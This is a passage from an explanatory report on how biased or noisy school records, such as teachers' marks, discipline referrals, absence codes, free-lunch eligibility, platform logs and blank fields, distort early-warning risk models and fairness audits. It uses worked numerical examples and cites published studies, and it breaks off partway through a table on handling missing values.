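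*Bias in grading* (2016), a meta-analysis by Malouff and Thorsteinsson, combined 20 experiments with 1,935 graders and found an average bias of 0.36 standard deviations. This average covers experiments on race, physical attractiveness, educational difficulties and poor earlier work, so it does not measure racial bias alone, though people sometimes treat it as if it did.

Individual teachers can also be biased when the average bias across teachers is zero. In *Understanding gender bias in teachers’ grading* (2022), 358 Dutch teachers showed no overall preference for boys or girls, but teachers with different gender stereotypes graded differently. A check of the district-wide average would miss this bias, and students in some classrooms would have false labels.

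### Teachers' marks against blind marks

Experiments show how teachers mark students they don't know. To study the marks teachers give their own students, researchers compare them with results from tests whose markers didn't know who the students were. Zanga and De Gioannis (2023), in *Discrimination in grading*, reviewed 37 school studies of both types. Of the studies that looked at race or ethnicity, 40% found discrimination, 27% found it only in some circumstances and 33% did not find it. About half of those that looked at gender found discrimination, mostly in favour of girls.

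In one of the largest comparisons, *Discrimination Goes to School* (Botelho, Madeira and Rangel, 2014) matched the mathematics marks of about 350,000 eighth graders in São Paulo with their results on a machine-scored state test. White students were 4% less likely to get a failing mark than equally proficient Black classmates. The estimated penalty was between 0.04 and 0.08 standard deviations of test performance. The gap remained in the published version, *Racial Discrimination in Grading* (2015), which also compared students with similar behaviour. It appeared only when the teacher was new to the students. Teachers who had taught them before marked Black and White students alike, perhaps because they no longer had to guess the students' ability.

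Comparing the marks teachers give to students with equal test scores can make fair teachers look biased. Suppose two groups would average 520 and 480 if a test measured knowledge exactly, and a fifth of the variation in test scores within each group is luck. If a student from each group scores 500, the best estimate of what each one knows is a fifth of the way back towards their own group's average, which gives 504 and 496. A fair teacher who knew both students well would, on average, give the student from the higher-scoring group a slightly higher mark.

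*New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers' Evaluations of Student Achievement* (Zhu, 2024) shows that luck in test scores can reverse the apparent direction of bias in teachers' ratings. In North Carolina, teachers rated each student's mastery of mathematics and reading on a four-point scale shortly before the state test results came out. Among students with the same test score, teachers seemed to rate Black students lower. After Zhu used students' other test results to correct for luck, teachers were 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points more likely to rate Black students as proficient in mathematics than White students with the same achievement. The tests may be biased against Black students, which would produce the same pattern. Ordinary marks could also show a different pattern, because these ratings had no consequences and the state told teachers to ignore things like missing homework.

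The correction does not always remove the whole gap. In São Paulo, it removed half. In the Netherlands, *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024), by van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, attributes 35% to 43% of the social-class gap in teachers' recommendations for secondary school to test errors, leaving more than half unexplained.

Teachers in Germany seem to favour students with an immigrant background when grading. Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026), in *Discrimination in Grading?*, found that these students trailed others by 0.62 standard deviations on a blind German test but by only 0.36 in their teachers' marks. In mathematics, the gap was 0.20 smaller in marks than on the test. Part of this difference could arise without favouritism. Marks also reflect things like class participation, and if these vary a lot among students but differ little between the groups, the gap measured in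 standard deviations shrinks. Comparing students in the same class and correcting for chance variation in test scores gives students with an immigrant background an advantage of about 0.10 standard deviations in German marks.

About half of the larger German figure came from minority students being in schools or classes with lenient marking. For a model that pools marks from a whole district, this difference in marking is also label error, even if every teacher is consistent, because a C from a strict school and a C from a lenient one count as the same outcome.

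The errors in marks seem real but mostly small, and their direction varies with the country, the subject and how well the teacher knows the student. A district therefore can't assume that marks understate what its minority students know.

### Marks that are unfair but real

A critic could object that a teacher's mark is itself the outcome. In São Paulo, the mark decides whether an eighth grader moves on to high school. A boy who does passing work but gets a failing mark does not move on, so on this view a model that predicts his failure is correct.

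The prediction is right if the label means "will have to repeat the course". An adviser would want to know that the boy is about to be held back, whatever the reason. But the same mark is a false record of whether he has learned the mathematics, and most schools would use the prediction as a measure of that. They would offer him a tutor when he needs a second person to mark his work. A school that used predicted marks to fill an advanced class would turn him away because of an error in a teacher's gradebook.

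The objection also fails for the girl who graduated from another school. Her old school coded her as a dropout, but that did not stop her from graduating, so the code is false.

### How much error an audit can survive

A district that suspects some of its records are wrong usually can't tell which ones. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out what an auditor can still conclude. They studied risk scores for offenders, where the records show arrests and miss the people who reoffend without getting caught. The auditor assumes how many bad outcomes the records miss, then calculates the best and worst cases for each error rate.

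The same method works for the hypothetical district from the start of this report, where 100 of A's 1,000 students and 300 of B's did not graduate on time. Suppose B's records are right, but 50 of A's recorded graduates left without a diploma. A's true false-alarm rate would be 40 of 850 if the system had flagged all 50, and 90 of 850 if it had flagged none.

| | Group A, as recorded | Group A, possible true values | Group B |
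|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 5% to 11% | 20% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 27% to 60% | 30% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 27% to 60% | 40% |

B's graduates get false alarms at a higher rate than A's in every case, since A's rate stays below 20%. The other two comparisons could reverse. An auditor who reported that the system misses more of A's non-graduates would be assuming that the records are right about those 50 students.

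Fogliato and colleagues found that small errors in recorded outcomes could overturn published conclusions. The risk assessment tool COMPAS had passed a calibration test against arrest records. It could fail that test if 4% of White defendants had reoffended without being caught, beyond any such cases among Black defendants. At 7%, it would fail regardless of which White defendants had gone uncaught. A second tool, built on Pennsylvania data, seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders, but it could be calibrated if the records had missed 6.9% of the White offenders who reoffended.

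They also tested whether the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates merely reflect unequal base rates. They assumed that enough White defendants had reoffended without being arrested to make the true reoffending rates equal. The gaps grew under most ways of choosing those defendants.

Many of these figures are worst cases, which assume that the false records fall where they do the most damage. Evidence on how often schools make mistakes can show whether such a case is plausible. Among the students with the lowest scores in Virginia's course model, 53.8% of White students and 47.2% of Black students passed. For biased marking to explain the whole gap, instructors would need to have failed about one in eight of the Black students whose work deserved a pass. That is close to the rate in Quinn's experiment, but a course mark combines many pieces of work, and the difference in final marks in São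 Paulo was much smaller. Virginia also counts withdrawals as failures, and these don't depend on marking. Biased marking probably explains only a small part of the gap, though nobody has compared Virginia's marks with blind ones.

### Fairness rules that make things worse

Some developers try to make a model fair by adding a constraint, such as requiring the same miss rate in both groups. The software can enforce this only against the recorded labels. In the transfer example, a system that flagged exactly the 200 real dropouts in each group would be fair, but its recorded miss rate would be 29% in B and zero in A. To make the rates equal, the software could also flag the 80 completers in B who were wrongly recorded as dropouts, or stop flagging 57 of A's real dropouts, but either change would make the system unfair.

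In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) found that imposing equality between groups can lower both accuracy and fairness if the labels are wrong more often for one group. Ordinary records don't show how many of their labels are wrong, so researchers often measure the effect of wrong labels by adding errors themselves. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023), for example, adds known amounts of error to test how well different correction methods work.

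### When another predictor does harm

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proved that adding a predictor can make a model worse when the label is systematically wrong. Analysts usually assume that an extra predictor can only help, because the software will ignore it if it is useless.

Suppose two schools have students who are equally able on average, and whose work deserves an average mark of 70. The lenient school gives work the mark it deserves, while the strict one takes off 10 marks. From one course to the next, the mark a student's work deserves tends to move halfway back to the average. Last year, Leo at the lenient school and Nina at the strict one each got 60.

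| | Last year's mark | What last year's work deserved | What next year's work will deserve | Next year's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo (lenient school) | 60 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Nina (strict school) | 60 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

A model that uses the school as an input will correctly predict marks of 65 for Leo and 60 for Nina, and so will rank Nina ahead of Leo for tutoring, although Leo is the weaker student. A model that uses only last year's mark will predict 62.5 for both, if the two schools have equal numbers of such students. Although this second model predicts the marks less accurately, its predictions are closer to the quality of the students' work, with an average squared error of 31, compared with 50 for the first model.

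The extra predictor does harm here because students at the strict school tend to get lower future marks, but do better future work, than students elsewhere with the same past mark. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved the general rule for models in which the prediction changes linearly with the extra predictor. Leaving that predictor out gives better predictions of the true outcome if, among students who are alike on the other predictors, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. But if the errors in the label are random and unrelated to any predictor, extra information helps as usual.

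They use the term "label bias" for both poor proxies and false records, but their evidence from real data concerns a proxy. Using data based on the American hospital patients whose costs were used as a measure of illness, they trained one model with 150 predictors and another with 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. Both models predicted future costs. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients.

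A school's analyst can calculate how a predictor relates to students' recorded marks, but not how it relates to the quality of their work. Adding race to Virginia's course model brought its predictions closer to students' recorded results. Whether it also improved predictions of what the students had learned depends on how fairly instructors marked them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a sample too small to train a model but large enough to show which predictors to leave out. A college could do this by removing the names from a few hundred exam scripts and paying other instructors to re-mark them.

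## Attendance, discipline, poverty and test records

A college can re-mark exam scripts to check how reliable its marks are, but the training data also include predictors such as absences, suspensions, free-lunch status and test scores. The errors in these predictors can differ between groups too, which is called differential measurement error.

A gap between groups in a record does not by itself show that the record is wrong. Suppose an attendance register shows that group A's students miss an average of 8 days a year and group B's miss 12. If those are the true averages, the register is accurate, even if B's students miss more school only because their bus is unreliable. If both groups actually miss 10 days, the register undercounts A's absences and overcounts B's. The register looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside it.

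### Random and systematic error

Random error makes recorded values too high about as often as too low, as when students make lucky or unlucky guesses on a test, and this makes the record a weaker predictor. Systematic error shifts recorded values in one direction.

The weakening is called attenuation. Reliability is the share of the variation in recorded scores that comes from real differences between students. If the errors are unrelated to anything else, then

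estimated slope = true slope × reliability.

Noise spreads out the recorded test scores without changing anyone's outcome, so a one-point difference in recorded scores predicts a smaller difference in outcomes. Suppose each point of real knowledge goes with 2.0 extra marks in a later course. The estimated slope will be 1.8 marks per recorded point if the test's reliability is 0.9, and 1.2 if it is 0.6.

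Now suppose the reliability is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, perhaps because B's students take the test in a noisy hall. The groups are the same size, and their real knowledge has the same average and spread. A single line fitted to everyone has a slope of 1.44, so it predicts that students who score 10 points below average will finish 14.4 marks below average, but those in A finish 18 marks below and those in B only 12. The model's predictions are therefore too high for A's low scorers and too low for B's.

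A threshold rule has a similar problem. If real knowledge has a standard deviation of 10 points and the school flags everyone who scores at least 15 points below average, it will flag about 8% of group A and 12% of group B, even though the two groups are equally knowledgeable.

Random error can be unfair even when it is equally large in both groups. Suppose the reliability is 0.6 for everyone, but B's students really do know less, by 10 points on average. A low score in A is more likely to be bad luck than the same score in B, so A's students will do better later. The difference between students with the same score is

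true slope × (1 − reliability) × real gap = 2.0 × 0.4 × 10 = 8 marks.

With a reliability of 0.9, it would be 2 marks. A model that ignores the group gives both students the same prediction, so it underestimates B's risk relative to A's. Bird and colleagues found a gap in this direction in Virginia, and noisy predictors could partly explain it.

As an example of systematic error, suppose Sam in group A and Theo in group B behave alike all year. Sam has two referrals on file, meaning that teachers have twice reported him to the school office. Theo has three, because his teacher reports things that Sam's teacher ignores. If each referral adds 0.05 to the risk score and the rest of their records gives both boys 0.17, Sam scores 0.27 and Theo 0.32. The hypothetical district's cut-off is 0.30, so only Theo is flagged.

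### Punishments for the same fight

Early-warning systems use discipline records to measure behaviour, but a suspension also depends on whether a teacher refers the student and which punishment an administrator then chooses. Researchers seldom know what the student did, so some compare students who took part in the same incident, usually a fight.

Lee, Liu and Penner (2026), in *Discipline Beyond Suspensions*, studied 1,823 fights involving students of different races, using two years of records from a Southern district with around 70,000 students. About 44% of the White students got an out-of-school suspension, and Black students in the same fight were 2.5 percentage points more likely to get one. About 0.3% of the White students had the fight reported to the school's police officer, and Black students in the same fight were 0.5 points more likely to have it reported. White students more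 often only lost privileges. The evidence for the suspension and police gaps is weak, since each had up to a one-in-ten chance of appearing if administrators treated both groups alike.

Shi and Zhu (2022), in *Equal time for equal crime?*, also found signs of racial bias in school discipline in two comparisons. They used statewide records to compare students involved in the same incident, and they followed individual students across incidents to see whether their punishment changed with the race of the other student involved. The second comparison helps to answer the objection that some students generally behave worse than others.

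The gap can be small, though. Chalkbeat's *As national debate over discipline heats up, new study finds discrimination* (2017) reports that Black students in Louisiana were suspended for a fraction of a school day longer than White students after the same fight. The researchers could not rule out that the difference depended on who had started the fight.

Education Research Alliance for New Orleans' *What are the Sources of School Discipline Disparities*, which summarises the Louisiana study, argues that schools that discriminate in such a visible case probably also discriminate where disparities are harder to see. Punishments in the Southern district offer little support for this. Among students referred for breaking the same rule, Lee and colleagues found few racial differences in punishment for offences other than fighting. However, they adjusted for each student's earlier referrals, which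 could hide some bias if teachers had made those referrals unfairly.

The larger gap appears before an administrator is involved. Black students made up 42% of the district but 62% of the students with a referral. That works out to about 35% of Black students and 16% of other students having at least one referral in two years. Unequal punishment for the same fight cannot explain this gap, because that comparison included only students who already had a referral. The gap must come from differences in behaviour, teachers' decisions about whom to refer, or both. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which teachers reacted more harshly to identical misbehaviour when the student was not White. So some of the referral gap is probably recording error, but the experiments don't show how much.

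### Absences with and without an excuse

Attendance records show both when a student was absent and whether the school decided to excuse the absence. *Disparities in Unexcused Absences Across California Schools* (McNeely, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes two students who each miss five days because they are ill. One has a family doctor and returns with a note, so the school excuses all five days. The other student's family cannot afford a doctor, so the school records five unexcused absences and sends a letter threatening court. Both students' absences are counted correctly, but if unexcused absences are used to measure disengagement from school, the second student will wrongly appear disengaged.

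Since 2013, California has let school administrators excuse absences for reasons not listed in state law. McNeely and colleagues found that only one of 40 randomly chosen middle and high schools had a written policy saying that staff had this discretion. In 2021–22, schools marked more than half of Black students' absences as unexcused, compared with 32% of White students'. Poverty does not fully explain the gap. Among disadvantaged students, the shares were 53% for Black students and 37% for White, and among other students they were 40% and 28%.

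In Maryland, "unexcused" is the default code for an absence in most if not all districts, so a student whose family sends no note gets the same entry as one who skipped school. Attendance Works' *Unpacking Unexcused Absences in Maryland* (2025) reports that 77% of Black students' absences and 47% of White students' were unexcused in 2023. At those rates, a Black student who missed 20 days would have about 15 unexcused absences, and a White student who missed the same number would have about 9.

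Rules on excused absences can favour some families. Maryland lists 11 valid reasons for absence, and its 24 districts can add others. Ten excuse family vacations, but only one excuses absences caused by "impoverished conditions". McNeely, Alemu and colleagues (2021) examined policies in a nationally representative sample of 97 districts. All 97 excused absences for reasons that White students often have, but not necessarily for reasons common among minority students.

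Recording error does not explain all of these gaps. Baltimore City marked 92% of absences as unexcused and St Mary's County 14%, so Maryland's racial gap partly depends on where students live. Some unexcused absences reflect disengagement. The economist Jing Liu found that students whose unexcused absences rose faster had a lower opinion of their school's culture. The California and Maryland figures do not compare absences with the same cause, so they are weaker evidence of unequal treatment than the studies of fights.

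How schools code absences can also change quickly. In St Mary's County, the unexcused share of absences fell from 42% to 14% in one year, while absenteeism did not increase. A model trained on the earlier records would give later students lower risk scores even if they missed just as much school.

### Free lunch as a measure of poverty

Schools rarely know what a family earns, so early-warning systems often use eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch instead. American students qualify for free meals if their family's income is up to 130% of the federal poverty line, and for reduced-price meals if it is up to 185%. Families on certain public benefits qualify automatically through direct certification. Other parents report their income on a form, which the school district approves.

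When a student qualifies for free or reduced-price meals, the family saves money and the district may receive more funding, so both gain from a generous assessment. Fazlul, Koedel and Parsons, in *Free and reduced-price meal eligibility does not measure student poverty*, note that federal rules stop districts from checking more than about 3% of applications without a specific reason. When districts do check, they fail to confirm eligibility in up to half of cases.

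The researchers compared free-meal eligibility in Missouri schools with direct certification and with census estimates of incomes near each school. The last two measures agreed on average, but the free-meal figures were 37% to 51% higher than the income rules implied.

Part of the excess comes from schools that offer free meals to every student. Schools with enough poor students have been able to do this since 2014–15, and many states then record everyone at these schools as eligible. When Fazlul and colleagues replaced these schools' figures with those from 2014, the excess fell by 9 to 15 percentage points. Eligibility was still 29% to 35% too high, so most of the excess has other causes.

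A school that gives all its students free meals can distort risk scores if it records them all as poor. Suppose two schools each have 500 poor students and 500 better-off students, and 20% of the poor students and 5% of the better-off students fail to graduate on time. The first school records poverty correctly, while the second serves free meals to everyone and records all its students as poor. A model that uses only this record will give everyone recorded as poor a risk of 15% (225 of 1,500). That is too low for the poor students at both schools and three times too high for the better-off students at the second. If a district then offers tutoring to students recorded as poor, a third of the places will go to students with a 5% risk.

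In the Missouri data, it is also easy to mistake a systematic error for attenuation, the weakening of a slope by random error. A school's average mathematics score was 0.017 standard deviations lower for each additional percentage point of directly certified students, but only 0.011 lower for each additional point of students eligible for free meals. If the free-meal share is about 1.4 times the true poverty share, each point of it represents less poverty, and that alone would reduce the slope from 0.017 to about 0.012.

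Subsidised lunch status can be a poor measure of income and still be a useful predictor. Domina, Brummet and colleagues (2017), in *Capturing more than poverty*, linked eighth graders in a Californian district to their families' tax records. K-12 Dive reports that 13% of the students who had not signed up for subsidised lunch appeared to be eligible. Yet lunch status predicted test scores even among students with the same recorded income. Domina and colleagues suggest that it may capture unstable incomes or educators' perceptions of a family's resources. Information about unstable incomes is useful to a model, but if lunch status reflects educators' assumptions about a family, the model could reproduce them in its scores.

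Direct certification is more accurate, at least for describing schools. *Measuring School Economic Disadvantage*, by Spiegel, Clark and colleagues, also used tax records and found that direct certification was the best widely available measure in Oregon. But it misses poor families who do not claim benefits, and Fazlul and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic families are under-represented in benefit programmes. If a district with many Hispanic families switched to direct certification, its poverty record could become more accurate overall but less accurate for Hispanic students.

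### Questions that are harder for one group

A student's test score depends partly on which test the student took. Wu, Weiland and Staines (2026) report in *The Chronic(les) of Absenteeism Measurement* that Boston schools could choose which of two state tests to give in 2015 and 2016, when Massachusetts was switching between them. The tests had different achievement levels, and no official state conversion met the researchers' needs, so they had to decide which levels to treat as equivalent.

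A test question can be harder for one group of students than for another with the same ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. For example, a mathematics problem might use a word that students learning English do not know, so some who could do the mathematics get it wrong.

A group may do worse on a test question because it knows less mathematics, so a lower success rate does not prove that the question is unfair. Test developers therefore compare students with similar scores on the rest of the test. Suppose that, on a 40-question test, 60% of students in group A and 45% in group B answered a question correctly, counting only students who got 20 of the other 39 right. The odds of a correct answer are 60 to 40 (1.5) in group A and 45 to 55 (0.82) in group B, so the odds ratio is about 1.8. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines this comparison across all score levels.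 A combined ratio close to 1 means that the question is about equally hard for students of similar ability in both groups.

A ratio far from 1 is a reason to review the question, but it does not prove that the question is unfair. One group's schools may have taught that topic less well. Random error in the matching score can also make a fair question look biased, because students with the same score may differ in what they know.

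One biased question hardly affects a total score. If it lowers B's success rate by 15 percentage points, B's average falls by 0.15 points on a 40-question test. If all 40 questions had the same bias, the average would fall by 6 points, but the method would detect little or no bias. B's students would have lower scores on the rest of the test too, so the comparison would match them with A students who knew less. Detecting bias that affects the whole test requires another measure of what students know.

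### Whether a biased record makes a biased score

Critics of early-warning systems often argue that a biased predictor must produce a biased score:

1. Schools record more misbehaviour for group B than for group A when students behave alike.
2. The system adds risk for each recorded incident.
3. The system therefore overestimates B's risk.

The argument holds for a threshold rule. If a school flags everyone with three referrals, it flags Theo but not Sam, and nothing in the rule corrects for Theo's extra referral. The third step does not follow for a trained model, because the software estimates from past outcomes how much risk goes with a referral.

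Suppose groups A and B are the same size and behave alike, but every student in B has one more referral than a student in A who behaves the same way. Suppose also that the chance of graduating depends only on behaviour.

| | Points that referrals add for Sam | Points that referrals add for Theo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for their behaviour | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed rule of 5 points per referral | 10 | 15 |
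| Model that does not know the group | about 7.5 | about 12.5 |
| Model that knows the group | 10 | 10 |

A model without group as an input gives students with three referrals an intermediate risk score, because they include both group A students who misbehaved three times and group B students who misbehaved twice. That score is too high for Theo, who is in group B, and too low for Sam, who is in group A. If group is an input, the model can learn that group B students do better than group A students with the same number of referrals, and subtract 5 points from group B students' risk scores.

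Real errors are rarely this uniform. If only half of B's students have a teacher who adds a referral, the model will subtract about 2.5 points from everyone in B. Students with such a teacher will still have scores that are too high, and other students in B will now have scores that are too low. Data on each student's teacher or school could help the model more than data on the student's group. Whether a school should give its model information about race is a separate question.

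The evidence also suggests that biased records do not always make minority students look too risky. Wisconsin's scores, which drew on suspensions and attendance, underestimated the risk of students of colour compared with White students, and Virginia's course model did the same for Black students. But both findings rely on recorded outcomes, so a score would look accurate if the same unfair treatment affected both the predictor and the outcome.

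Maryland's attendance rules show how this can happen. Many districts deny credit for make-up work after an unexcused absence, and ten have policies that allow or require schools to hold students back a year for truancy, whatever their academic performance. Attendance Works describes two students with asthma who miss similar amounts of school. The one with a doctor gets help with missed homework, while the one without a doctor cannot hand in make-up work, and her grades suffer. She has become more likely to graduate late, so a model that gives her a higher risk score is accurate.

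If a flag brings tutoring, lowering the student's score to correct for the unfair code would give her lower priority for help she now needs. If a flag makes teachers expect less of her, the accurate score adds to a penalty she did not deserve. In either case, accepting her homework would help her more than adjusting the model.

A school can sometimes leave the disputed excuse code out of its predictions. In Boston, Wu and colleagues tested how well absences in eighth grade identified students with low scores on that year's state mathematics test. The AUC was 0.673 for unexcused absences and 0.670 for all absences, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A system built to predict those scores could therefore count total days missed and ignore the excuse code, with almost no loss of accuracy. This might not work for predicting late graduation in a district that holds students back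 for truancy, because the code itself can delay graduation there.

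## Logins and blank fields

Early-warning systems draw conclusions about students from missing records as well as from recorded events, such as unexcused absences. A system may count a week without logins as a week without study, or a blank test score as a zero.

### How clicks become hours

When a student opens a page on a learning platform such as Canvas, the software stores the account, the page and the time. It doesn't store how long the student spent reading, so analysts estimate this from the gap before the next click. They also need a rule for long gaps, when the student may have been reading or asleep. *Equity-Oriented Educational Data Science* (Yu, 2022) used two rules for Canvas records. One ended a study session after 30 minutes without a click. The other counted the time between clicks as study, but substituted 90 seconds for any exceptionally long gap and for the unknown time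 after the last click.

Suppose a college applies the 90-second rule to gaps of more than 30 minutes. A student who reads a page for 25 minutes, spends 15 minutes on a quiz and then closes the laptop gets credit for 25 + 15 + 1.5 = 41.5 minutes. Another student who takes 50 minutes to read the same page, but otherwise does the same, gets credit for 1.5 + 15 + 1.5 = 18 minutes. The slower reader worked 25 minutes longer but gets credit for less than half as much time.

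Analysts use clicks, logins and session times to measure "engagement", which can include effort, attention and attitude. The case for this is mostly practical. Johnston (2025) notes that observation, interviews and questionnaires are hard to use on a large scale and often unreliable online, whereas platforms log everyone's activity without interrupting anyone. According to Hershkovitz and Alexandron (2025), many scholars also consider logs more authentic than exams or questionnaires. A student can exaggerate her effort more easily in a questionnaire than in a log, but she would also struggle to correct a misleading log. Tshidi (2025) points out in *The two-way mirror of learning analytics* that Canvas records students' actions without showing them how anyone interprets the records.

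### Ten hours that look like four

Hannah and Luis each study ten hours for the same course. Hannah does all her studying on the platform. Luis has no internet at home, so he downloads the files on campus and studies offline for six of his ten hours. The platform's log shows ten hours for Hannah and four for Luis.

A model can treat a group unfairly if many of the group's students study offline, as Luis does. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 students who study ten hours and 100 who study four. In both groups, 90% of the ten-hour students and 60% of the four-hour students pass. Everyone in A studies online, but half of B's ten-hour students do six of their hours offline, so the log shows only four. The college flags everyone with four logged hours.

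| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 100 | 150 |
| Flagged students who pass | 60 | 105 |
| False-alarm rate | 60 of 150 = 40% | 105 of 150 = 70% |
| Miss rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 5 of 50 = 10% |

The groups study equally hard and pass equally often, but students in group B who pass are far more likely to get a false alarm. Nevada's GRAD score, which uses students' and parents' logins, could have a similar fault.

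The college could at least discover this by comparing the students it flagged with those who passed. It could not if it used engagement as the outcome, for example by training a model to predict which students will become inactive. Luis's four hours would then be a false label, and a model that predicted four hours for him would look correct.

### What logs agree with

In *The validity and utility of activity logs*, Motz, Quick and colleagues (2019) compared the Canvas logs of 9,021 Indiana University students with their instructors' ratings of their engagement. The logs and ratings were closely related, but what counted as engaged behaviour depended on the course. They sorted 473 courses into six types. In the most common type, the typical student had spent 13 minutes on assignment pages by the time of the rating, compared with about 15 hours in another type, so an hour on these pages would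 suggest hard work in the first type of course but neglect in the second.

In many courses, the logs identified students who would get poor grades about as well as the instructors' ratings did. This is good evidence that logs contain useful information, though the ratings are not fully independent of the logs, because an instructor who notices that a student hasn't submitted anything on Canvas will probably rate that student lower.

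Logs seem to be worse at measuring what students think and feel. Henrie, Bodily and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the potential of LMS log data as a proxy measure*, asked students how well they had concentrated and whether they had wished they were doing something else. Overall, the logs were not a statistically significant proxy for their answers. The choice of log measure also matters. Chen and Hsu (2025), in *Integrating Learning Analytics and Learning Theories*, found that students who spent more time on a platform and made more practice attempts performed better, but that the number of logins alone was not related to performance.

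Logs also depend heavily on how instructors teach. At the university in Yu's dissertation, only 21% of course enrolments had any recorded activity in Canvas in autumn 2016, because many instructors did not use it. By early 2020 the share was 77%. When the pandemic moved teaching online that spring, students' logged time almost doubled, and after classes returned to campus it fell below its earlier level. These swings probably reflect the changes in teaching format more than changes in how hard students studied.

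Nobody seems to have measured how much logs undercount studying by students with poor connections, shared devices, jobs or assistive technology. Times Higher Education's *Tracking student engagement data ‘complex and contested’* describes a paper by Elva Retnawati, a doctoral student, in which she warns that participation data leave out offline study and learning from peers. For example, a student who shares a laptop may print the readings, and a blind student may copy them into a separate program that reads them aloud. A student who works in the evenings may study after midnight, and one of Yu's measures of study habits was the share of time online between midnight and 6 a.m. Logs can also overcount, since a student whose connection keeps dropping may have to log in many times.

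The available comparisons between groups don't suggest that logs always make disadvantaged students look idle. Before the pandemic, low-income students and students from under-represented minorities at Yu's university had slightly more sessions and logged time than their classmates, by less than 0.07 standard deviations. But the figures could be the same if these students studied much more than their classmates and did more of it offline. A college could check for this by asking a sample of students to keep study diaries and comparing the diaries with the logs. Boitcov, Gorbunova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Self-Regulated Learning Strategies in Blended Learning*, similarly checked the meaning of clicks against a questionnaire and interviews.

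### Clicks, college files and surveys compared

In a 2020 study that the dissertation reprints, Yu and four colleagues tested whether platform logs make predictions more or less fair than other records. They followed 2,093 students in ten fully online introductory science and public health courses at a large American university. The institutional records covered gender, family income, parents' education, minority status, transfer status, SAT scores and high-school grades. The platform logs covered clicks from the first five weeks of each course, and a survey covered study habits and confidence.

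The models predicted whether each student's final grade would be above the class median, so the "bad outcome" was finishing in the lower half. In the study, success is the positive result, so the table converts the study's error rates.

| Records used | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 62% | 47% | 30% |
| Clicks | 60% | 49% | 31% |
| Survey | 53% | 60% | 34% |
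| Institutional and clicks | 67% | 35% | 31% |
| All three | 68% | 35% | 30% |

None of these models is very accurate, given that guessing would be right about half the time. Clicks were about as useful as institutional records, and models that used both missed far fewer students than models that used either alone, but adding the survey made almost no difference.

The institutional model wrongly flagged successful students from under-represented minorities, low-income families and families without a college graduate more often than other successful students. Deleting any one background variable made little difference. The click model largely avoided these disparities, which suggests that logs are not always the least fair source. However, it missed a larger share of the women in the lower half than of the men. When the researchers predicted grades over the following year instead, it also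 missed more Asian, Hispanic and first-generation students.

The click model may have raised fewer false alarms for disadvantaged students because it had no data on their backgrounds. Suppose half the students in each of two groups click a lot. In group A, 30% of the frequent clickers and 50% of the others finish in the lower half. In group B, the shares are 50% and 70%. If the college flags everyone who clicks little, the false-alarm rate is 42% in A and 38% in B, while the miss rate is 38% in A and 42% in B. Group B struggles more but gets fewer false alarms and more misses, even though the clicks are recorded perfectly.

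Yu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. It doesn't fit the women, who had better grades than the men. The women may instead have clicked more often regardless of how likely they were to succeed. Yu and colleagues argue that when a flag leads to optional tutoring, missing a student who needs help is worse than a false alarm, so adding institutional records may be justified despite their bias.

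Logs probably work best in fully online courses like the ones in this comparison, because most study there leaves some trace. The researchers chose such courses for this reason. In a course taught mainly in a classroom, the click model could do worse, and it could be harder to tell students like Luis from those who aren't studying.

Later work has not settled whether the result holds elsewhere. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, report that most studies of college predictions have found more false alarms for successful students from racial minorities, with Yu's click data as an exception. Their own models, which used national survey data without clicks, also raised more false alarms for successful Black and Hispanic students. Opoku, Pei and Xing found that standard models trained on data from Britain's Open University were often biased, but they did not separate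 the effect of clicks from the effect of other records. Kung and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable models do not compromise accuracy or fairness in predicting college success*, returned to the university in Yu's click study, but they too combined clicks with institutional records.

### Why a field is blank

Blank fields raise a similar question, because a blank can have many causes and the file seldom says which one applies. An example is the incomplete first-generation field at the Ontario college described earlier. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, use the three standard categories:

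- Values are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a blank is unrelated to anything in the data, as when a clerk loses a random box of forms.
- They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on facts that are on file. For example, eighth-grade marks may be blank more often for students from other states, but among those students the blanks have nothing to do with the marks.
- They are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when students with low test scores don't report them.

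The name "missing at random" is misleading, since it allows one group to have far more blanks than another.

Whether a field is blank can also depend on the outcome. Suppose 100 students have the same true test score and 30 of them fail. The score is missing for half of those who fail, because they left before anyone asked for it, and for a tenth of those who pass. If an analyst deletes the incomplete records, 15 failures and 63 passes remain, and the estimated risk falls from 30% to 19%. If the blanks had been unrelated to failing, deleting those records would have left the estimate near 30%.

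*CURE-like, not cure-all* (2026), a study of laboratory courses, found that students' grades predicted whether they completed its surveys. Because the courses were over, the researchers could use the grades to estimate the missing answers. An early-warning system can do this for past students but not for current ones, whose grades don't exist yet.

### Four ways to handle a blank

Suppose six students apply to a college, and students 5 and 6 come from schools that don't offer its entrance test. Their true scores in the table are what they would have got if they had taken it.

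| Student | Group | School mark | True score | After deletion | Filled with zero | Filled with average | Multiple imputation, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | A | 80 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
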